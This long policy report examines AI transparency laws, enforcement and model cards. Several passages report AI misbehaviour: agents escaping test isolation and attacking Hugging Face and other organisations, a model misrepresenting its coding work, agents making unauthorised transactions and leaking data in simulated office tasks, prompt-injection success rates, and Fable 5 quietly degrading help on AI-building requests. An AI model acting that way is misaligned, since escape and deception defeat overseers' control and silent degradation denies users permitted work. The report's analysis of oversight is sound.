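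SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. Large developers face a similar ban on misstatements about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. These bans give readers some reason to trust the chapters on severe risks more than a launch post about coding skills, which the bans don't cover. They may also lead a company's lawyers to prefer fewer and vaguer claims, because the bans apply to whatever the company says on these subjects, and it doesn't have to say anything beyond the required summaries.

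Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect them. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. In the EU, fines for AI developers can reach 3% of yearly sales, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales.

Outsiders may also struggle to tell which models the law covers. Coverage depends on training compute, but companies don't have to include that figure in their transparency reports. The AI Office can obtain it for models on the EU market, while a reader in California has to rely on the company or on an outside estimate. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, considering, among other factors, whether people outside a company can verify that a model is covered.

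### What California receives in confidence

Some of the highest risks may come from models that a company uses internally before releasing them, or never releases. The company doesn't have to publish a card for these models, because it must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model to others. But SB 53 does require large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that prepares for disasters, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must send these every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they tell the agency about.

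The agency must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law. California's legislature justifies this in the statute on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials therefore learn about the risks of unreleased models from a summary, while developers don't have to tell customers or researchers that an assessment took place.

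Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the agency within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU Code sets deadlines shorter than 15 days for some events. For example, a signatory has five days to send the AI Office a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

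Employees can also give officials information that doesn't appear in a card. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The statute's own protections don't list journalists or the public as recipients.

### New York, Illinois and federal law

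The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups California's law with later ones in New York and Illinois as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A large developer therefore has to consider three state governments when it writes its public documents, and because the laws overlap in subject, it has a reason to write one document that will satisfy all of them.

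A federal law could change this arrangement, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent or stricter federal standard for reporting incidents, so that a company could follow one procedure. A company that chose this option and then broke the federal standard would also violate SB 53. In November 2026, though, a group of policy researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment described the federal government as still working out how to govern the most advanced models, and hoped that California's experience would inform its decisions.

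### Enforcement up to December 2026

In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which had taken effect only weeks earlier. The group said OpenAI broke its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework, meaning OpenAI considered it capable of helping cause significant harm through cyberattacks.

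SB 53 made it a legal duty for a company to follow its framework, which a year earlier had been only a voluntary promise. The Midas Project couldn't sue for penalties under the law, but it could compare OpenAI's conduct with the company's commitments because both the framework and the rating were public. Its accusation doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called that a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

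The statute's definition of a critical safety incident may explain why the law didn't cover the attack. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets, which is a serious breach but far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

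California pursued OpenAI under older laws instead. The state announced a subpoena to the company in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a provision on public nuisance. The complaint accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped.

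According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint claims that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the difference doesn't prove deliberate concealment, because the undisclosed incidents may have been minor or OpenAI may still have been examining them. But it does show that a public count can reveal little when the company decides which incidents to include.

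OpenAI had acknowledged in August that experimental models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Xinhua reports that the company promised more isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on internet access and more monitoring, and said the incident hadn't affected its customers' data. The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, court orders to stop the alleged practices, and any profits from them. The penalty for a single violation is much smaller than SB 53's maximum, but the claim doesn't depend on SB 53's definition of a critical incident.

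The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after the attack. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic by October. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

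*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that formal proceedings against the two companies could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December, the Commission was still saying publicly that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced proceedings against either company.

Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, because it exempts research and the attacks happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code gives some support to that broader reading, because Samwald and colleagues ask companies to assess a model's risks throughout its development, including before it reaches the market. But the Code is voluntary and can't settle what the Act exempts.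 If the exemption covers the tests, the regulator with the strongest right to a model's full safety report could have little power over accidents during testing.

### Do these laws produce useful evidence?

The main defence of SB 53 is that governments have to act before they understand the technology well. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a paper led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Making rules too early may lock in bad policy, but waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious harm. The paper's answer is to let companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices, and to make them disclose the evidence behind those practices. Officials can then check the claims and write better rules.

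This gives the published documents a purpose beyond informing today's readers. A summary too technical for a legislator might still help advisers draft the next law. Outsiders can also judge a company against its published framework, as the accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

Ziosi and colleagues know this kind of policy well but are also involved in it. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU Code's safety chapter. One co-author now works for California's Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic. Ziosi and colleagues also concede that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better reporting of serious incidents, which suggests that the "verify" half of their formula is still incomplete.

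Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in November 2025 that nobody systematically verifies what companies publish. SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to check transparency reports or frameworks when companies publish them, though it does require the Office of Emergency Services to review the critical incident reports that developers send it. Companies must say how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. Whistleblowers and the threat of a lawsuit offer some protection against false claims, but mostly after someone suspects a problem.

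Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) measures SB 53 against ten principles, including safety, accountability and data stewardship, and finds only partial or vague alignment. It calls the law "foundational but limited" and questions whether rules centred on disclosure are an adequate answer to catastrophic risk. That finding of weak alignment depends on the chosen principles, some of which SB 53 was never meant to implement. The concern about disclosure is harder to dismiss, because publishing an assessment doesn't make a model safer unless someone acts on it.

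The objection is weaker against the EU Code, under which the AI Office receives test methods, full results and samples of a model's answers. Officials there can use these to do a real check if they have the staff and expertise. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they have them, because the reports and any questions about them may stay confidential.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services has to publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical incidents it has reviewed. Under the law's current definition of a critical incident, that report could leave out the attack on Hugging Face.

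## Do the cards give business customers what they need?

The EU form doesn't cover how often a model fails, so business customers depend largely on what AI companies choose to tell them about it.

A bank that wants to build a call-centre assistant on a frontier model needs to know whether the model suits the job and how often it will make mistakes with the bank's own callers and documents. It also needs to know which safeguards apply when its software uses the model through the programming interface (API), because some exist only in the developer's consumer app. Its compliance staff will ask what happens to callers' data, and its engineers will want warning before the model's behaviour changes. The September 2026 cards for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 help most with judging whether the model suits the job and which safeguards apply through the API.

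### Fitness for the task and error rates

Anthropic's card is the better guide to what a model is good at. Its capabilities chapter covers legal work, office documents, healthcare, coding and performance in several languages. Anthropic also reports that the new model matches or beats Fable 5 on coding tasks at roughly half the cost. On factual questions without reference material, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A bank that would rather have its assistant decline to answer than misquote a fee might prefer the older model, although the two models' net scores are almost the same.

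A software company that sells to clinics can also use the Astra card to help it choose between models. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test built around clinicians' work, compared with 60.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because long answers tend to earn more points, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by about 3.5 points. The score is an average of points on a marking scheme and doesn't give the share of answers that could harm a patient.

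The most useful error rates in the Astra card come from simulated office work, in which the model uses email, web browsers and sales software. OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but each had a safe solution. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must stop and ask for approval.

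| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

From these results, the bank could tell that it should keep a person in charge of approving payments, because even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in about one test in 23. It could also tell that it needs separate protection against data leaks, which the policy didn't reduce for Astra. But like the card's other safety scores, these rates don't predict how often failures will happen in ordinary use.

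The card also includes a measure of prompt injection that is more like the one Anthropic publishes for its small Haiku model. On a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, a security testing company, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A bank whose assistant reads incoming email should therefore plan for some attacks to succeed.

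The bank has to measure its own error rate, which no card could give because it depends on the bank's documents, its instructions to the model and what its callers ask. A card can make the measurement easier by describing the developer's tests in enough detail for a customer to adapt them.

### Which safeguards come with the API

In the consumer app, the developer writes the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. A business that uses the API usually writes its own, which can make the same model behave differently. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai, its consumer site, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Without them, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. The bank should plan for this higher rate unless it writes comparable instructions.

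OpenAI ran its deception tests without the standard instructions used in its own products, so the tests match an API customer's conditions more closely than a ChatGPT user's. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra, and when a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often. A software company could use these comparisons to decide whether to upgrade.

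Other protections in the Astra card apply more widely. OpenAI says it monitors for signs of misaligned behaviour in all external use of Astra that involves tools, which should include API customers' agents. But some protections for users under 18, such as reminders to take a break, are features of ChatGPT, so a company that builds a homework tutor on Astra would have to create its own. OpenAI also ran its tests for this age group with its under-18 protections switched on, so the scores may overstate the safety of a product that lacks them.

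Safeguards can also block legitimate work. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.1's filters will stop some harmless requests in sensitive fields, less often than Fable 5's did at launch but more often than Claude Opus 5's. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, meaning the system never handed a request to a weaker model. A bank would probably see few fallbacks, but a biotechnology company could see far more than the average and might need to apply for Mythos.

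A buyer also has to check which version each score belongs to. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to measure the underlying model and Fable 5.1 to measure what ordinary customers get, and it labels each section with the version tested. A biology score for Mythos may overstate what a Fable customer will get, because Fable may refuse the task.

### Data handling and notice of changes

The Anthropic card has a section on the data that Anthropic used for training, but none of its section headings concerns customers' data. Anthropic put a section on data privacy in its launch page for Fable 5.2 instead. Data privacy can decide a purchase before anyone looks at test scores. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable 5. A bank with strict rules on account information might have been unable to use the model on those terms.

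The cards are also a poor way to tell customers about changes. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the tests. A clinic's supplier that had used the scores to compare models in the 19 days since release would have relied on wrong numbers, and would learn of the correction only by returning to the page. OpenAI also cautions that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than those it launched. A customer's own test results can therefore go out of date even if the model's name stays the same.

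Fable 5 is a more serious example. In the card released with the model on 9 June, Anthropic disclosed that it was limiting the model's effectiveness on requests related to building frontier language models. Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Customers would get worse help without any sign of the cause. An engineer trying to explain poor answers would have had to find one paragraph in a very long card.

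Anthropic revised the *Claude Fable 5* card on 11 June. It now describes a safeguard that passes these requests to an Opus model, in line with the company's other safeguards. According to Interconnects, the cybersecurity and biology filters notify users when they take effect. The disclosure helped customers mainly because outsiders read the card closely and publicised what they found.

### Where customers get the rest

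Businesses often buy a finished product instead of access to a model, and some suppliers document the product itself. Microsoft publishes transparency notes for its Copilot assistants. Sidhpurwala and colleagues consider these notes functionally equivalent to system cards, and say they cover the data a product uses, its safety boundaries, the ways it can fail and the controls available when deploying it. The bank would learn little about data or controls from a table of benchmark scores. Amazon uses a similar format, the service card, for its AI services.

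OpenAI also writes separate guidance for developers, such as *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which covers a free filter that detects harmful text and images, including its purpose and training data. Companies put compliance documents on trust portals, which are websites for customers' security and legal staff. Anthropic's portal holds its compliance framework for California and EU rules. The Fable 5.1 card links to it and names Anthropic Ireland as the provider of the company's models in the European Economic Area, which a European bank's lawyers would want to know. Customers must sign confidentiality agreements to see some other documents.

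Government buyers can ask for documents as a condition of purchase. In December 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on what federal agencies must request from vendors of language models. A small company has no such bargaining power and usually has to rely on public information when deciding.

### Customers who run the model themselves

A business that downloads an open-weight model can keep its data on its own machines and decide when to update. It also has to supply its own safeguards, so it needs to know how the model fails. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the cards seldom provide this information. They examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, but only 376 included safety-specific fields, and 106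 had an acceptable use policy.

Even those numbers probably overstate how much a customer can use. Chae and colleagues assessed safety coverage by searching for keywords, and a vague warning can contain the same words as a detailed test result. They found that many cards say only that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer tested it or what went wrong. The bank needs to know, for instance, whether the model still refuses when a caller pretends to be a bank employee or escalates a request over several messages.

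Customers don't seem to reward developers for better safety documentation. Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of governance terms in its card. *What's documented in AI?* did find that cards had a moderate effect on downloads, but customers could respond to a fuller card without caring about its safety section. Chae and colleagues also included only very popular models, which makes any effect of popularity harder to detect.

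Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for open-weight models. In it, the developer would describe the model's heritage, meaning the earlier models and artificially generated data that shaped it, explain where its safety behaviour came from, and report safety tests in enough detail for a customer to use the results. Heritage matters because developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers. A bank that adopts the small model may get the larger model's errors or its tendency to refuse requests, without knowing that a larger model was involved.

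They also want standard use policies and new licences. About 61% of the models in their sample have permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0, which give developers little legal room to forbid particular uses. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19% of the sample, but doesn't mention it in their cards or licences, so a customer could break the policy without knowing it exists.

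Customers have more to gain from the safety card than from the licences. Buyers benefit from knowing a model's history, but many would rather have a licence with fewer restrictions, so stricter terms would mainly protect the public. The safety card also needs a way to make developers complete it. Chae and colleagues found that documentation varies mostly by developer, and developers who leave the optional safety sections of today's cards empty could do the same with a new template. Chae and colleagues therefore call for ways to enforce a minimum level of disclosure.

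### Cards for whole deployed systems

Like the Instagram feed, the bank's assistant would have many parts. Besides running a model, it would search the bank's documents, filter answers and transfer difficult calls to staff. *Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the business software company Red Hat, proposes a "Hazard-Aware System Card" that covers the whole system, including its intended use, data origins, measured performance and known limitations.

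The more original part of the proposal is a running record of safety flaws. Security teams already track software vulnerabilities by CVE numbers, identifiers from a public catalogue. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would give each AI safety hazard a similar number, the AI Safety Hazard ID. If a supplier found that its assistant revealed notes on an account when a caller phrased a question in a certain way, it would assign the flaw an ID and record the fix in the card. The bank could then check whether its version included that fix. If the card were machine-readable, as the proposal recommends, the bank's software could check this itself, which would be much better notice than a change log on a web page.

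Retraining a model may only make a failure rarer, whereas a software patch can often close a particular security hole completely. A caller might still trigger the failure with different words, so an entry marked "fixed" would mean little without a test and a remaining failure rate. The bank or its supplier would also have to write the card, since the model's developer doesn't know what they built around the model. Smaller companies may not have the staff to keep such a card up to date.

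### A card that a deployer can act on

In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image contains child sexual abuse material. It covers intended uses, integration into a child safety system, testing by early partners and known limitations. Deployers have wanted similar guidance for OpenAI's general content filter. In the thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked whether a score of 50% for sexual content meant pornography or "a woman in a short skirt". A reply urged OpenAI to publish the score at which the filter flags an image.

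OpenAI offers the new classifier free of charge to organisations it approves. They must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that helped OpenAI build the tool. The classifier looks for new material, which complements hash matching, a method that recognises copies of images investigators have already identified.

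OpenAI estimates that the classifier flags 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A platform that now checks 1,000 flagged images a day could expect to check about 520, and each would be nearly twice as likely to show abuse. Reviewers at fal, which hosts AI models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video company, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Because the two companies counted different outcomes, readers can infer little from these figures about how the classifier's accuracy differs between them.

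ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety tools, adds in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that the card explains why precision (the share of flagged images that really show abuse) can be much lower on a live platform than in a test. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. In a test set where half of the images are abusive, about 99% of its flags are correct. On a platform where 100 of a million uploaded images are abusive, it catches 90 of them but also flags about 10,000 innocent images, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

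A deployer can use this information to set the classifier's threshold. With a higher threshold, staff review fewer innocent images but the classifier misses more abuse. The deployer can also work out how many trained reviewers it needs, and decide never to close an account on the classifier's output alone.

The card's most troubling figures concern race. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It was therefore about 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss images in the first group. A deployer could lower the threshold or add checks, but this would produce more false alarms. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the article, led the 2018 model card proposal, which asked for this kind of breakdown.

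The reviewers also found gaps. OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video, and ROOST notes that it performs worse on images of the youngest children, so a video platform or a hotline that handles many such images needs other tools as well. Rodriguez and colleagues object to the use of American racial categories, which don't measure physical appearance, and want OpenAI to investigate the disparity and show improvement. These reviewers aren't fully independent, since ROOST built the classifier into its own moderation software for the launch and Camille François, another co-author of the article, works at ROOST.

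The largest gap is that a platform can't compare the card's figures with those of competing products, because the card is, according to ROOST, the first for a classifier of this kind. OpenAI can't fill this gap alone. It calls in the card for a shared, independent benchmark, and ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of these tools.

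## Can researchers check the safety claims from the cards?

A platform that uses OpenAI's image classifier can test the classifier on its own uploads. Researchers who doubt a company's claim about a severe risk can rarely test it themselves, because they lack the test questions, the graders' instructions or the version of the model that the company tested. They have to judge the claim largely from the card. The most detailed recent cards give them enough information to follow the company's argument and find weak points in it, but not enough to repeat the tests.

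### What a check requires

Suppose a company reports that its model scored 40% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and concludes that the model couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon. A researcher who wants to check that conclusion needs eight details:

- The exact model version. Companies test several versions during training, and one with safeguards may refuse questions that it could have answered.
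- The task. A score of 40% is close to guessing if each question offers three answers, but it could be impressive if the model has to write its own.
- The prompting and tools. A model that can search the web and try again usually scores higher, so a poor set-up can make a capable model look harmless.
- The sample size, in both questions and attempts, since a model can do well once by luck.
- The uncertainty. On a test with 33 questions, the margin of error around 40% is about 17 percentage points either way.
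- A human baseline. The score means little to a reader who doesn't know how novices and experts do on the same test.
- The threshold. The company should state which score would have worried it, and ideally it chose that score before running the test.
- The reasoning from score to conclusion, including any evidence that points the other way.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned requirements like these into a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They started from a checklist one of them had written earlier and consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, the prompting and tools, the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns a full point, half a point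 or nothing for each criterion.

The standard counts only information in the card itself. If the paper introducing a test gives experts' scores, a company gets no credit for them unless it repeats them in its card. This strict rule helps readers who don't know the earlier literature. The standard is more lenient about hazardous details. A company can leave them out and still earn the point if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body vouches for them in the card. It can also black out the dangerous parts of a sample question and still show how hard the question is.

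McCaslin and colleagues designed the standard to measure reporting alone. A company could get full marks for a badly designed test if it disclosed enough for a reader to see the flaws, so a high score is no evidence that a model is safe.

### How three 2025 reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed. For its best-documented test, Anthropic's report at least partly met 11 of the 23 applicable criteria, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for long-form questions on biological risk.

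The companies had different gaps, so they could improve by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one company, and the other seven were met by none. No company printed a sample question, fully described its prompting and tools, or stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion. A researcher needs all three to know whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

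Two of the omissions made results look more reassuring than they were. OpenAI used an easier form of a virology test, with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on the harder form it recommends, which requires the model to pick out every correct answer. On that form o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier form had not shown. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and possibly level with them on the other three. However, one of those comparisons used the model's score on an easier version of the test and the experts' score on a harder one.

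Reed and colleagues all helped to write the standard they were applying, and some of the grading required judgement, but they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. They chose three of the most detailed reports available, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. Their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time, and Anthropic's cards from 2026 are consistent with that.

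### A biological claim from September 2026

In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic claims the underlying model doesn't cross a threshold called CB-2. A model would cross it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic already treats the model as crossing a lower threshold, which is being able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

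The claim is worth checking because it is a close call. In June, Anthropic called the same conclusion about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and it considers Mythos 5.1 modestly more capable.

The best-documented evidence is a harmless laboratory puzzle that Anthropic ran with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a measured score for an unnamed property. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Designing biological sequences is useful in medicine but could also be an early step towards a weapon. The table compares Anthropic's account of this test with the eight details.

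| Detail | What Anthropic reports | Enough for a check? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The final version of Mythos 5.1 | Yes |
| Task | The goal and both scoring measures, but no sample sequences | Partly |
| Prompting and tools | Two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, one million tokens and standard scientific software, but not the prompt | Partly |
| Sample size | Eight attempts per model, but not the number of sequences | Partly |
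| Uncertainty | Charts of individual attempts and the range of scores, without the points for attempts below the human median | Partly |
| Human baseline | 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field, who had two to three hours each | Yes |
| Threshold | Two marks for this test: the 75th percentile of the human participants and the best participant. CB-2 itself has no score | Partly |
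| Reasoning | Two pages on why the model falls short of CB-2 | Yes |

This is much more than any of the three companies offered for most tests in 2025. But the RNA scores don't support Anthropic's conclusion by themselves. On prediction, the model's average beat 90% of the human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat all of them. Anthropic calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for judging the risk, and it bases the conclusion mainly on reports from people who worked with the model. They said it rarely had original ideas, went along with weak plans, sometimes misrepresented published findings and gave overconfident estimates.

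Anthropic documents this human evidence less fully. Its card includes the 0-to-4 rating scale and a chart of each expert's ratings. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters and so much disagreement, a different panel might have given different ratings. Researchers can't investigate the disagreement because the card contains no transcripts or extracts from the sessions.

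The card is also inconsistent about which version of the model Anthropic tested. In the summary of its findings, Anthropic says it ran all the chapter's evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it says the experts generally worked with an earlier version that had no safeguards. This matters because Anthropic suspects the earlier version had somewhat worse judgement, and poor judgement is one of its main reasons for concluding that the model falls short of CB-2. Anthropic says it saw similar weaknesses in the final version and that the mismatch modestly reduces its confidence.

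Researchers also can't tell whether the model would have done better on the RNA task with more resources. Anthropic ran a second version of the test with 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens, but it also showed the model eight graded reports from earlier attempts. Any improvement could have come from the extra time or from the graded reports.

The most important omission, which Reed and colleagues found in all three earlier reports, is that Anthropic doesn't say what evidence would have led it to conclude that the model had crossed CB-2. Even an average score above the best human participant's on the RNA task wouldn't have settled the question, since Anthropic treats the test as only one early indicator. This approach may be reasonable for a danger that no single score can capture, but it means that an outsider can't disprove the conclusion by pointing to a result.

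Researchers could conclude from the card that Anthropic's claim is plausible, but they would need the session records and a new panel of experts to confirm it. The test sequences are harder to share. Anthropic says the model can't have learned the answers in training because the sequences are unpublished. Publishing them would let outsiders repeat the test once but would spoil it for later models. Dyno graded the RNA results and other outside specialists graded a team exercise, but Anthropic reports no outside review of the overall CB-2 conclusion.

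Claims of this form may become less common. OpenAI already says that GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so researchers have to check the claim that its safeguards are strong enough. That takes different evidence, such as how hard testers tried to get past the safeguards and how long they had. The current version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so researchers would need another checklist for safeguards.

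### Who ran the test, and on what terms

Even a well-described test can mislead if the evaluator had only two days, a restricted model and a contract that depended on pleasing the developer. In *Audit Cards* (April 2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues proposed a checklist for reporting such context. They read 25 earlier works on AI audits and evaluations and scored how strongly each recommended reporting a given item, from 0 for no mention to 2 for a central argument. They also interviewed ten experts, who helped refine the list.

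They then used the checklist to score 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and early 2025. Some came from developers and others from outside evaluators. A report received 2 for covering an item comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out.

| Item | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
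| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Justification for the choices they made | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions behind the test | 0.56 |
| Access to the model, time and other resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity, including how evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Only 7 of the 20 reports specified what access and resources the evaluators had. Only 3 gave any details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these details tended to concern the people who supplied the human baseline, not the evaluators. No report stated when its findings would expire, for example after further training or a change in how people use the model.

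The seven reports by METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test frontier models, and by government institutes all scored zero for integrity too, so independence alone didn't lead evaluators to disclose the terms of their work. The low score therefore doesn't only reflect the fact that a company testing its own model has no outside evaluator to describe.

Google DeepMind's four documents in the sample had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. The card for Gemma 2, an open-weight model, scored lowest, and the long technical paper on Gemini 1.5 scored highest. This fits the company's practice of keeping its cards short. A researcher who read only the card would have greatly underestimated how much Google DeepMind was willing to disclose.

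Staufer and colleagues used a coarse scale and scored only whether a report covered an item, not the quality of the evaluation. Their interviewees said evaluation reports are mostly written for technical readers and help evaluators more than policymakers. If so, the low scores show that the reports left out information that even the readers they suited best needed.

### Developers' tests compared with outsiders'

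The gaps are wider for harms to society than for weapons. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with model releases and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It scored the detail on each from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough information to understand and interpret the result.

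Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of that difference comes from sampling. The team searched for outside studies by subject, so a bias study was included because it tested for bias, while a developer's report received a zero for every subject it skipped. The figures are therefore better evidence of where a researcher can find usable results than of how carefully each side works.

Outsiders can't fill every gap in developers' reports. They can test a model for bias once it is available, but only the developer knows how much computing power it used in training or whom it paid to label the data. Just 8% of the reports covered data and moderation work, and outsiders published almost nothing on it.

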